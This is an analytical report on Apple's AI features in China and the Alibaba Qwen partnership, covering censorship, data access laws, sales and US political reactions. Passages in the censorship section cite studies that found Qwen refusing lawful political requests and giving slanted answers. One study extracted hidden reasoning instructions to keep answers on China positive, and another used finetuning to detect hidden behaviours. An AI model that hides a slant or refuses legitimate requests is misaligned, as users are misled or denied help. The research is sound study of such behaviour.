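The evidence favours the comparison with ChatGPT. Apple names three places where Qwen appears, and users can leave it off in all of them. A phone with Qwen switched off still translates calls, edits photos, summarises mail and rewrites text, because Apple's models do that work on the device. If Qwen were the backbone, these features would stop without it. The articles that gave Alibaba the larger role appeared before Apple published its design, when reporters had little to go on except the companies'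 general statements and anonymous sources.

The Next Web is still partly right about Siri. Without Siri AI or Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own assistant in China is fairly limited, and a user who wants it to plan a trip or explain a contract will need Qwen. On iPhones elsewhere, Apple's own server models can handle many of the harder requests that might otherwise go to ChatGPT. Qwen is optional, like ChatGPT, but Chinese users will probably have more reason to turn it on.

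How much Chinese users rely on Qwen will depend partly on how often Siri offers to pass a question to it. Apple has not published the rule for when Siri does this. If Siri offers Qwen only for documents and long pieces of writing, Apple's models will handle most everyday requests. If it offers Qwen for nearly every factual question, Alibaba will supply many of the answers that Chinese users associate with Siri.

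## Who controls the answers and the users' data

China's content rules apply to Apple's own on-device features as well as to Qwen, though outsiders know much more about how Qwen behaves.

### The reported filter on Apple's own models

In February 2025, the month Joe Tsai announced the partnership, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg described how Apple planned to comply. Apple's own models would run on Chinese phones much as they did on American ones, and Alibaba's software, also on the phone, would check what the models wrote and alter anything the government objected to. Gurman called Alibaba "the censorship layer for China" in a post quoted in Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report*. The government would be able to request changes through Alibaba whenever it wanted to restrict something new.

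Chatbot companies usually filter text on their servers. A filter on the phone could apply downloaded rules to text that never leaves the device, such as a summary of a friend's message about a protest, without Alibaba seeing the message.

Neither company has confirmed that the layer exists. China Daily and Xinhua covered consent and training in their reports on the October 2026 announcement but did not mention a filter. In June 2025 iDownloadBlog attributed the same claim to the *South China Morning Post*, but the details are so close to Bloomberg's that the newspaper was probably repeating Bloomberg's report. Gurman also wrote in his post that Apple was not using Alibaba to run its AI models. Qwen now answers questions inside Siri, so either his account was incomplete or Apple's plans changed.

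Some kind of filter is still likely. Apple's models had to pass the content tests for registration, and a provider must stop any illegal output it finds. Replacing a small filter on millions of phones is much easier than retraining a model. It is less clear that Alibaba runs the filter or passes on the government's requests. The registered provider is Apple's own Shanghai subsidiary, so the authorities can give orders to Apple directly.

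### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

Researchers have tested Qwen and its Chinese competitors extensively. In one of the larger comparisons, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media.

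When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, compared with 0 to 2.8 percent for the five models from elsewhere. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models did not refuse more often simply because they were weaker. Pan and Xu did not test Qwen.

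Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) included Qwen3.8 Max, a recent version of Alibaba's Qwen, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
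|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

These are averages for requests in English, so Qwen's own rate may be higher or lower. Because the wording was otherwise identical, general caution cannot explain the gap between China and other countries. The American models had a smaller gap.

The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to mobilise others, compared with 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise even when these supported the government. This pattern resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were stricter about criticism than those censors, refusing 42 percent of requests that criticised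 the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to classify requests instead of helping with them, its labels for which ones mobilised others and which only expressed an opinion matched theirs in every case they compared.

The results in Chinese matter more for Apple's customers. The gap between requests about China and those about other places was much smaller in Chinese, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing. For example, they directed the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help. Such replies made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. A user who gets one may not realise that the model has declined to help.

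### Slanted answers

A model that never refuses can still give a one-sided answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared three generations of small open-weight Qwen models on 16 pointed questions in Chinese about topics such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
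|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about events in Western countries, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the newest Qwen models as the most open of the three generations.

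Sixteen questions is a very small sample, and AI judges tend to see political evasion where people don't. In a related task, the judge labelled 43 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. But human reviewers also found the slant, classing 94 percent of 32 Chinese-language answers from Qwen2.5-7B as propaganda and 3 percent as accurate. On the same questions, they classed 88 percent of answers from GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as accurate and none as propaganda. Chinese developers therefore seem to have some choice in how they train their models, and Alibaba's models were at the stricter end.

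StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, summarises a Swedish-funded study in which researchers got Qwen to reveal its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to keep answers on China "positive and constructive, avoid criticism, and emphasize achievements", and another to be neutral and objective about the United States. A model's account of its own instructions is not always reliable, but this one fits what Frank measured.

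### What training does and what a filter adds

A Chinese AI service can restrict answers in two ways. The developer can train the model to refuse or give the official view, and the company that runs the service can add a filter that blocks questions or deletes answers. Training affects every copy of the model, whereas a filter affects only the service that uses it.

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues intercepted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 to study the filters. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 versions five times. Qwen's service blocked 62 versions at least once, compared with 186 for Baidu's chatbot, the most of the five, and 14 for ByteDance's Doubao, the fewest.

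About three quarters of Qwen's blocks came before the model had written anything, and others came afterwards. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen wrote a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent it to the browser, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. In this case, the restriction came entirely from the filter.

Alibaba Cloud, which sells access to Qwen to other companies, also has a filter. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models gather information, the filter blocked Qwen at every step on the Wikipedia articles about three former Chinese leaders, Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, Qwen3 Max returned server errors on sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stopped the prompts before they reached the model.

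Frank, however, tested open-weight models without Alibaba's service and its filters in between, so the slant must come from the models themselves. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) indicates that it probably comes from the later stage of training, in which Alibaba taught Qwen how to respond to users. The researchers took a Qwen2.5 model that had learned only to predict text and adjusted it until its internal activity on harmless material matched that of the finished version. The match carried over to every subject except politically sensitive Chinese topics. A pair of Llama 2 models from Meta showed no such exception.

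How much the model and the provider's service each shape the answers varies between companies. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how readily 19 models complied with requests built on political claims. The Chinese model Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often when the claims were critical of China. Its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts, which can explain at most 28 of those points. The service seems to matter more for DeepSeek-R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the model's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the version on Amazon's cloud showed no such difference.

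Chinese iPhone users who turn on Qwen will probably face both kinds of restriction, because Alibaba runs the models on its own service under Chinese rules. Apple has not said what Siri will show when Alibaba's filter blocks a question.

Apple's own models may also have acquired some of the slant if Apple started from Qwen's open-weight models or trained them on Qwen's answers. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Building them without Qwen would not guarantee neutrality either. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* in which Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent. The slant matters less in most of what Apple's models do in China, because tasks such as translating a message or proofreading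 an email leave little room for political opinions.

### What leaves the phone

If all of Apple's own features in China run on the device, as 爱范儿 reports, neither company needs to receive the emails, calls and photos those features process. Questions, documents and pictures go to Alibaba only when the user agrees. Baidu presumably receives a picture, or data derived from it, when someone uses image search.

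The main promise about this data appeared in the Mac guide that Apple withdrew in August 2026, which, Baptista reported, stated that Alibaba could not use the data to train or improve its models. Apple's customer service then told Chinese media that the Qwen feature had not launched, according to TechNode's *Apple says mainland China has not launched Qwen integration* (2026). In October Alibaba itself promised not to train its models on requests or responses from the integration.

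A company can keep that promise and still store every request. The published terms, as China Daily and Xinhua report them, do not specify how long Alibaba keeps the data, which employees can read it or when Alibaba would give it to the authorities. They also contain no promise from Baidu.

Users also have to trust what Alibaba says about how it handles their data. Outsiders can inspect the software of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and users can export a log of the requests their devices send there. Apple has not announced a similar way to inspect what happens on Alibaba's servers. Encryption between the phone and the server does not solve this problem, because the server has to decrypt a question before Qwen can answer it.

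### Signing in with a Qwen account

Under terms Apple announced in 2024, OpenAI does not store requests from users who use ChatGPT without an account, and Apple hides their IP addresses. If users sign in, OpenAI's ordinary data policies apply. Qwen always requires a login.

A Qwen account lets Alibaba link a request to a customer and to that person's other conversations with Qwen, and it may reveal who the customer is. Chinese rules on synthetic content have required providers to verify users' identities since January 2023, for example through a mobile number. Ablove and colleagues note that many Chinese chatbots accept only mainland numbers, which are tied to identity cards. They also found that Qwen's web service labelled conversations by subject, with tags such as "Politics" and "Censorship". The tags show that a provider can easily sort conversations by political topic, though they may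 only have helped users organise their chats, and Alibaba may not use them in Apple's version.

In August, 9to5Mac inferred from the account requirement that the Chinese government would probably be able to monitor use and that Apple's usual privacy protections were unlikely to apply. Apple later added its own sign-in option, which might keep the user's name or phone number from Alibaba, but the companies have not published what Apple passes on. The content a user submits could still identify them, as with a rental contract that includes the tenant's name.

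### What the Chinese state can demand

Several Chinese laws give the authorities access to data that companies hold in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law of the same year obliges network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when those agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

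The agencies must follow what the 2021 law calls strict approval procedures, but the law does not require a warrant. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but they generally need a judge's approval to get the contents of messages, and companies can challenge orders in court. Companies in China have little realistic chance of challenging an order. The 2021 law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without Beijing's permission.

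China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits what personal data companies may collect, and it also applies to government bodies. But a government body does not have to tell people it is handling their data if the law requires secrecy or if telling them would obstruct its official work. A user might therefore never learn that their requests to Qwen had reached the police.

Some user information may reach the authorities even if they don't ask for it. Under the Interim Measures, providers must protect what users type and must not collect unnecessary personal data. But if a provider finds that someone is using the service for illegal activity, it must act against the user, keep records and report the matter. Chinese law treats some political speech as a crime, so this duty could cover prompts that would be lawful elsewhere.

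These laws establish what the state can demand, but they don't show how often it makes such demands. There is no public evidence that the authorities have sought data from Apple's Qwen feature, which was still in testing in early December. Apple's longer record with iCloud, its online storage service, gives a better idea of how such an arrangement can work.

### The Guizhou precedent

In July 2017, weeks after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple announced that it would store Chinese customers' iCloud data in the south-western province of Guizhou. Its partner was Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the provincial government. On 28 February 2018, GCBD took over iCloud operations for accounts registered in mainland China. The service held customers' photos, documents, contacts and phone backups. The new terms gave both Apple and GCBD access to the data, and customers who objected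 could close their accounts.

The main dispute was over the encryption keys, the codes that make stored data readable. Apple had kept them in the United States, so Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get the contents of an account. Reuters reported in February 2018 that Apple would store the keys for Chinese accounts in China. The authorities could then use Chinese law to demand the data.

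Human rights groups, including Amnesty International, warned that the police could use the data against dissidents. Critics cited Yahoo, which had given Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao in 2005. Apple replied that it had argued against applying the law to iCloud and lost, and that closing the service would have left customers with less privacy and security. It also said it had created no backdoor and that it alone, not GCBD, would control the keys.

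A *New York Times* investigation in May 2021 cast doubt on how well that control protected users' data. It reported that state employees physically managed the computers and that the keys were in the same data centres as the data. Apple had also given up an encryption technology it used elsewhere, because China would not allow it. The newspaper found that GCBD had become the legal owner of the data, which let the authorities direct their demands to GCBD instead of Apple. The newspaper had no evidence that the government had gained access to the data in this way. Apple said that it had never compromised the security of its users in China and that it still controlled the keys.

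Apple's published figures show a change. Between mid-2013 and mid-2017, it received 176 requests from Chinese authorities and did not hand over the contents of any account. In the three years after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, it provided contents in nine cases, the *New York Times* reported. The number is small, but it covers only requests that Apple itself received and counted.

Apple has less control with Qwen than it had in Guizhou, because Alibaba has to read each request and Apple holds no key that could stop it. Alibaba is a private company, but it is subject to the same laws as GCBD. But Alibaba receives much less data, because Qwen gets only what the user sends, while iCloud can copy a customer's whole photo library automatically.

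### What on-device processing protects

On-device processing protects people best against mass collection. When the phone summarises mail or translates a call by itself, no server needs a copy of the text, and the authorities cannot get text from Alibaba that it never received. Apple's AI features should add little to what companies in China already hold about users who leave Qwen off and do not use Baidu's image search.

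The protection covers only the AI processing. If someone removes a stranger from a photo on the phone and then saves it to iCloud, the picture still goes to GCBD's servers. A message that the phone translates still passes through the messaging service the user chose.

Running a model on the phone does not free it from censorship either. The government can still require changes to the filter or the model, and it reportedly has to approve updates to Apple's models. If Bloomberg's account is right, some of the censorship even happens on the phone itself, where software checks text that a server would never have seen.

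Software that checks text could also be changed to report it. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to scan photos on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. Critics argued that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. There is no evidence that the Chinese software reports anything. Researchers can look for signs of reporting by monitoring what a test iPhone sends, much as Ablove and colleagues did with chatbots, but they have no comparable way to see what Alibaba does with a request after it arrives.

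## What Apple and Alibaba gain from the deal

Press reports often explain the deal as Apple's answer to a sales problem in China, although its sales there recovered about a year before its own AI features were due there. Jing Daily's *Apple gets approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* described the deal as a bet that Qwen's tools could narrow Huawei's lead. In October 2025, Yicai's *Apple Predicts China Growth Return After Quarterly Decline* attributed Huawei's and Xiaomi's gains partly to their greater success in rolling out AI features.

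### Apple's China revenue since the iPhone 16

Apple reports revenue for Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan as well as the mainland. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024.

| Quarter | Greater China revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $15.0 billion | −0.3% |
| October–December 2024 | $18.5 billion | Fell |
| January–March 2025 | $16.0 billion | Fell |
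| April–June 2025 | $15.4 billion | Rose |
| July–September 2025 | $14.5 billion | −3.6% |
| October–December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| January–March 2026 | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| April–June 2026 | $18.8 billion | +22% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% |

Most of these figures are from Apple's *FY24 Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*, *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*, *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) and *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026). Yicai reported the July–September 2025 result, and Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) gives the latest one.

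Apple's revenue in the region was about $82 billion over the last four quarters, up 28 percent from the previous four and about 17 percent of the company's total. The biggest jump came in October–December 2025, when Apple led the Chinese smartphone market. In *China Smartphone Market Declined 0.8% in 4Q25*, Wong and Guo (2026), analysts at the market research firm IDC, attribute this to the popularity of the iPhone 17 and discounts on the Pro models.

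In the nine months to June 2026, Apple's revenue also grew faster in Greater China (30 percent) than in the Americas (11 percent), where its AI features had been available since 2024. The comparison is rough because Greater China started from a weak year and Apple noted that a stronger renminbi had helped. Although Greater China revenue grew in the latest quarter, it fell short of the $18.75 billion analysts had expected, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026).

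### Why Apple's market share rose

Apple gained market share in China, a useful second measure because revenue in dollars depends on exchange rates and on which models people buy. IDC estimates in *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China’s Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026) that Apple's share of Chinese shipments, the phones that makers send to sellers, rose from 13.9 percent in April–June 2025 to 18.1 percent a year later. Apple had not officially launched any AI features in mainland China in either quarter.

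Apple's share rose mainly because it shipped more phones, and only a little because the market shrank. Apple shipped 9.6 million phones in the earlier quarter, as Devdiscourse's *China smartphone market reverses to decline in Q2* reported, and about 12 million in the later one, when the whole market was about 66 million. If Apple had shipped only 9.6 million again, its share would have been about 14.5 percent.

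IDC attributes the growth mainly to prices. From late March 2026, memory chips and other components became more expensive, and most Android phone makers raised prices or cut specifications. Apple and Huawei kept prices steady and added promotions. Apple had also signalled that its models for the second half of the year would cost more, so some people bought an iPhone 17 sooner. IDC also credits Apple's strong brand but does not list AI among the reasons.

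Counterpoint Research (2026), another market research firm, estimated that Apple's shipments grew 23 percent and gave much the same explanation. It added that the price rises had brought premium Android phones closer in price to iPhones.

Apple raised Mac and iPad prices in June, citing a memory shortage caused by the AI boom, but left iPhone prices unchanged, the Associated Press (2026) reported. It could afford to hold iPhone prices because its gross margin on products was 40.1 percent that quarter, up from 34.5 percent a year earlier. The AI boom therefore probably helped Apple in China by making its rivals' phones more expensive.

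Shipments may overstate how well iPhones were selling. According to Counterpoint Research, every major brand except Huawei sold fewer phones to consumers than a year earlier during the four weeks around 618, a shopping festival in June. Either Apple did much better in the rest of the quarter, or some of the extra iPhones were still in shops at the end of the quarter.

Apple's shipments then stopped growing. In July–September 2026 it shipped 4.3 percent fewer phones than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Its share still rose from 15.8 to 17.8 percent, but only because the whole market shrank by 15.4 percent. According to 凤凰网科技's *Q3中国手机出货再跌15.2%，但600美元以上高端机却卖爆了* (2026), IDC attributed Apple's decline to fewer models and said the new ones had been received better than expected. Another likely cause is that some customers had bought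 in the spring to avoid higher prices.

### Why the sales figures do not settle the question

Apple's revenue grew strongly for four quarters without AI features in mainland China, but the company might have sold more phones with them. Apple's price advantage in early 2026 could have hidden the loss of customers who wanted AI and bought a Huawei or Honor phone instead.

Buyers also knew that Apple's AI features might come later, because its partnership with Alibaba had been public since February 2025. Any iPhone 17 would run them once they arrived, and some people may have bought one partly for that reason.

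Apple's weak sales before the recovery are also poor evidence that it needed AI. Its shipments fell by 9 percent in January–March 2025 and by only 1.3 percent in the next quarter. Devdiscourse attributes the improvement to price changes on some iPhone 16 models that qualified for government subsidies. Huawei's lead also has explanations other than AI. Counterpoint Research credits its pricing and strong demand for one phone, the Enjoy 90 Pro Max, and IDC mentions its widening range of models.

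### Whether Chinese buyers choose phones for AI

There is little direct evidence of what Apple and Alibaba gain from the deal. The largest relevant survey is by the Swiss bank UBS, which asked more than 7,500 smartphone users in the United States, Britain, Germany, China and Japan. About 24 percent said they would replace their phone early to get Apple's AI features, down 5 percentage points from the previous survey, according to IT之家's *逾7500人洞察：瑞银称苹果Siri AI吸引力降5个百分点，24%愿为其升级iPhone* (2026). The share who said the features would make no difference to them rose 3 points to 31 percent.

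These results combine all five countries, so Chinese users could be more or less interested in AI than the average. UBS did publish a separate Chinese figure for plans to buy an iPhone within 12 months for any reason. Wallstreetcn reported that it was about 15 percent, one point lower than a year earlier.

A November 2026 survey by the American bank JP Morgan looks much better for Apple, with 78 percent of Chinese Android users saying they would consider switching to an iPhone, according to InternetUA's *Майже 80% власників Android у Китаї замислилися про купівлю iPhone* (2026). But JP Morgan questioned only 150 people in China, and those who would consider an iPhone may not plan to buy one. The published summary does not mention AI as a reason to switch.

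In *With China in Apple’s AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026), Counterpoint Research writes that Chinese consumers are arguably among the world's most aware of AI and most inclined to prefer it, but gives no figures. China Daily reported that AI phones made up more than 53 percent of Chinese smartphone shipments for the first time in early 2026. That does not prove that consumers prefer AI, because if most new phones come with it, people will buy them whether or not they care about it.

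The December release will be a limited test of demand. 王, a reporter at the *National Business Daily*, points out that it gives owners of older iPhones a new reason to upgrade, but owners of eligible phones just get a software update. The release will also be a poor test of demand for AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user, because it won't include Siri AI. IDC thinks phones with capable agents could start a new wave of upgrades, perhaps in 2028–2029, but only if hardware, operating system, apps and AI models work closely together.

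China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) reports that experts expect Apple's launch to increase competition among phone makers. The effect on Apple's sales will be hard to measure because the iPhone Duo is also new and memory costs are still affecting prices across the market. On current evidence, the first features seem more likely to help Apple keep its customers than to win many new ones.

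### What Alibaba gets

Alibaba gets Qwen built into the iPhone's software. About 95 million iPhones in use in China in July 2026 could run Apple Intelligence, according to Counterpoint Research. The number has presumably grown since then with sales of new models.

Alibaba could reach about 95 million people through the iPhone, but they first have to turn Qwen on and log in. If one in ten did so, about 9.5 million people would use Qwen through the iPhone, some of whom would already be using Alibaba's app. Neither company has published a forecast.

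The login requirement could bring Alibaba new Qwen accounts. A person who creates one to ask Siri about a contract may later use Qwen's own app, where Alibaba controls the whole product. Alibaba will benefit less if people who sign in through Apple do not get an ordinary Qwen account.

The deal also brings Alibaba prestige. Apple chose it over several Chinese rivals, and Alibaba Cloud can cite this when it sells Qwen to other companies, especially foreign ones that want a supplier in China. The value of this endorsement is hard to measure, and Baidu can also call itself an Apple partner.

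Neither company has disclosed a payment. Apple's reported fee to Google is a poor guide to what it might pay Alibaba, because Google's technology underlies Apple's main models outside China, whereas Qwen is an optional extra. Apple might pay Alibaba for each request, pay a fixed fee, or pay nothing and offer access to its customers instead. Alibaba runs large models on its servers for every answer, so without payment from Apple, a popular feature could cost Alibaba a lot before bringing in any revenue.

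Alibaba's US-listed shares rose 3.7 percent on 15 July, the day of the registration, The Next Web reported. The rise may reflect investors' relief that the regulator had finally approved the service, but it is weak evidence of how much money Alibaba will make from the deal. Other news or a general rise in Chinese technology shares could also have lifted the price that day. Investors had known about the partnership for seventeen months, so the price already included some of its expected value, and they did not know the deal's terms.

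### Whether the deal could improve Qwen

US lawmakers care whether the deal improves Qwen because they fear that Apple is strengthening a Chinese AI company. The most obvious way for Alibaba to use the deal to improve Qwen would be to train it on iPhone users' questions and the answers they received. Alibaba has promised not to do this. Even if it broke the promise, the gain might be limited, because Alibaba already gets real conversations from Qwen's own chatbot. Requests from iPhones would add more conversations, along with photos and documents that people might not otherwise upload.

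Alibaba can learn from the service without training on what people write. It can measure how often requests fail and how long answers take, and see which kinds of task are popular. Its published promise does not clearly rule this out. This data would help its engineers decide what to fix, though any company that runs a large chatbot collects similar data.

The promise covers only the Apple integration. If iPhone users switch to Qwen's own app, Alibaba's ordinary terms apply to their conversations there. The deal could therefore still give Alibaba more training data, depending on how many people switch and what those terms allow.

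Alibaba could also learn from the reported joint work on Apple's model for China. Its engineers may have seen how Apple tests answers, or how it fits a capable model into a phone's limited memory. But Reuters described Alibaba as supporting Apple's training, so Alibaba seems to have given more help than it received. Alibaba could also read about Apple's on-device models without a partnership, because Apple has published a good deal about them.

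Other companies are already adapting Qwen for phones. The day before the registration, PrismML, a start-up from the California Institute of Technology, released compressed versions of an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. PrismML had reduced the model from about 54 gigabytes to under 4, or little more than one bit per parameter, and said it could run on an iPhone 15. The Next Web reported that Apple was in talks with PrismML about its compression technique. If Apple used such a model, it could process requests on the phone without sending Alibaba any data.

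The direct technical benefit to Alibaba is therefore probably small as long as it keeps its promise. The commercial benefit could be larger, and Alibaba could spend income from new customers on better models. But this depends on how many iPhone users turn on Qwen and whether Apple pays for their requests, neither of which is known.

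## How US officials and lawmakers responded to Apple

US officials began asking what Alibaba would gain from the deal soon after Joe Tsai announced it in February 2025. That May, the *New York Times* reported that the White House and the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan group that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had questioned Apple executives. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) attributes the newspaper's account to three people familiar with the discussions. Nearly everything known about the meetings comes from the *Times* report.

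### What officials asked in 2025

US officials asked how much data Apple would share with Alibaba and whether it had promised anything to Chinese regulators, according to Tech Edition's *Apple-Alibaba AI deal raises concerns among U.S. lawmakers* (2025). AppleInsider reported that they also asked whether Chinese companies would get access to advanced AI models. Apple's executives reportedly struggled to give clear answers. The National Pulse, a conservative news site, dates Apple's meeting with the Select Committee to March.

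Apple may not have known all the answers by then, because it had only recently submitted its features to the CAC, which could still have demanded changes. It may also have preferred to keep the terms private. TechRadar's *Apple-Alibaba deal raises concerns over data access with US lawmakers* noted that Apple's public silence could mean the deal was unfinished or just reflect the company's usual secrecy.

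The harshest public criticism came from Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois congressman who was then the senior Democrat on the Select Committee. According to Tech Edition, he called Alibaba a "poster child" for military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. He also said it was "extremely disturbing" that Apple had not been open about the agreement, though some reports wrongly applied those words to the deal itself.

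Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said, "We just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster," as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s AI partnership with Alibaba raises alarms in Washington*.

Officials also discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar them from working with American companies. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies were examining Alibaba's ties to the Communist Party and the Chinese military, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025). No agency is known to have ordered Apple to end the partnership.

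### The objections and the replies to them

According to Asianet Newsable, officials worried that the deal could strengthen Chinese AI, spread censored chatbots, and expose Apple further to Chinese laws on data and censorship. Apple and Alibaba declined to comment at the time, according to The Decoder's *US officials warn Apple's iPhone AI deal with Alibaba may boost China's*. The best answers to these worries therefore come from financial analysts, the terms announced in October 2026, and the way the Chinese version works.

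Krishnamoorthi's main fear about Chinese AI was that Alibaba would use iPhone users' data to improve its models. Alibaba has promised not to train on requests or responses, which would address this fear if it keeps the promise. The deal could still help Alibaba develop better models by bringing it money or prestige. Investors seem to have thought the deal mattered. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8 percent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the *New York Times* report, though disappointing results had already been pushing them down. Catherine Lim, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that Alibaba might delay research spending until the position was clearer.

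Apple's defenders argued that withdrawing would hurt the company. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba" and that its phones would become less competitive without a Chinese AI partner. This is a good commercial argument, although Apple's sales later recovered without AI features. It is weaker on security, because a deal can be good for Apple and still help Alibaba. A better reply to the security concern is that customers who left Apple would mostly buy phones from Huawei, Xiaomi or other Chinese companies, and so would use Chinese AI anyway.

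The published design partly addresses the questions officials asked about data in 2025, because Alibaba gets only what a user agrees to send. Most of those users live in China, where the authorities can already demand data from the companies that serve them. But Apple has still not said publicly what it promised Chinese regulators, which matters more now that ChinaTechNews.com has reported that the Chinese government must approve updates to Apple's models.

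The reply to concerns about censorship is that Apple did not create the restrictions and could not remove them by staying out. Any chatbot sold legally in China must follow the same content rules. The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence does not replace ChatGPT on phones sold elsewhere, so the deal does little to spread censored chatbots to other countries.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to Apple's own conduct, saying the partnership would let it "turn a blind eye" to the fundamental rights of its Chinese users. Apple is offering a censored service under its own name, so this objection stands even though Huawei's customers face the same restrictions. Apple's best defence is the one it used over iCloud in China, that customers would be worse off if it withdrew. That defence is weaker for a new chatbot than for a storage service people already relied on.

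### No known public objection after the registration

No US official or lawmaker appears to have publicly objected to the deal by name since the CAC registered Apple's service in July 2026, and there is no sign of a hearing or bill about it. This does not seem to have changed after Reuters reported in August that Alibaba had helped Apple train a model, or after the October announcement and the November test version.

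The House Select Committee on China would be the most likely source of an objection, because it questioned Apple in 2025 and often criticises American companies. Its news summaries between 10 August and 17 September cover TikTok, Harvard University and the American banks helping the fashion company Shein to sell shares, but not Apple's deal (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In October the committee drew attention to new Starbucks stores in Xinjiang and commented on a government order banning DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, but its summaries for that month, which run to the 28th, do not mention the deal either.

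The House Select Committee on China remained interested in Alibaba. On 8 July, the day the CAC reportedly registered Apple's service, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Ted Leonsis, the owner of Washington's professional ice hockey and basketball teams. He asked for details of a partnership between Leonsis's company and Alibaba, according to the committee. A month earlier, the Pentagon had added Alibaba to its 1260H list of companies it regards as Chinese military companies.

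The committee remained interested in Apple. In the week of the CAC's notice, Moolenaar and George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, urging him not to authorise American purchases of Chinese memory chips, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). They said they were alarmed that Apple and other technology companies wanted to buy the chips, but they did not mention Apple's partnership with Alibaba.

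There are several possible reasons for the lack of public criticism:

- Officials may have raised their concerns in private. In 2025 the public learned of the March meeting only in May.
- The final design may have reassured some of them, because Qwen is optional and Apple is offering it only in China.
- They may have decided to deal with Alibaba as a company, through measures such as the 1260H list, and not with each of its partnerships.
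- Lawmakers may have had other priorities, such as memory chips or the House inquiry into Airbnb and other American firms that use Chinese models.
- Diplomacy may have played a part, since President Trump was preparing to host Xi Jinping at a summit in September.

There is too little public evidence to choose between these explanations. Diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation, because seven senators publicly criticised another of Apple's plans involving China two months before the summit was due. Lawmakers are also unlikely to have missed the news. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) covered the July registration for the technology trade press, and general news outlets reported the later steps, as in Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026).

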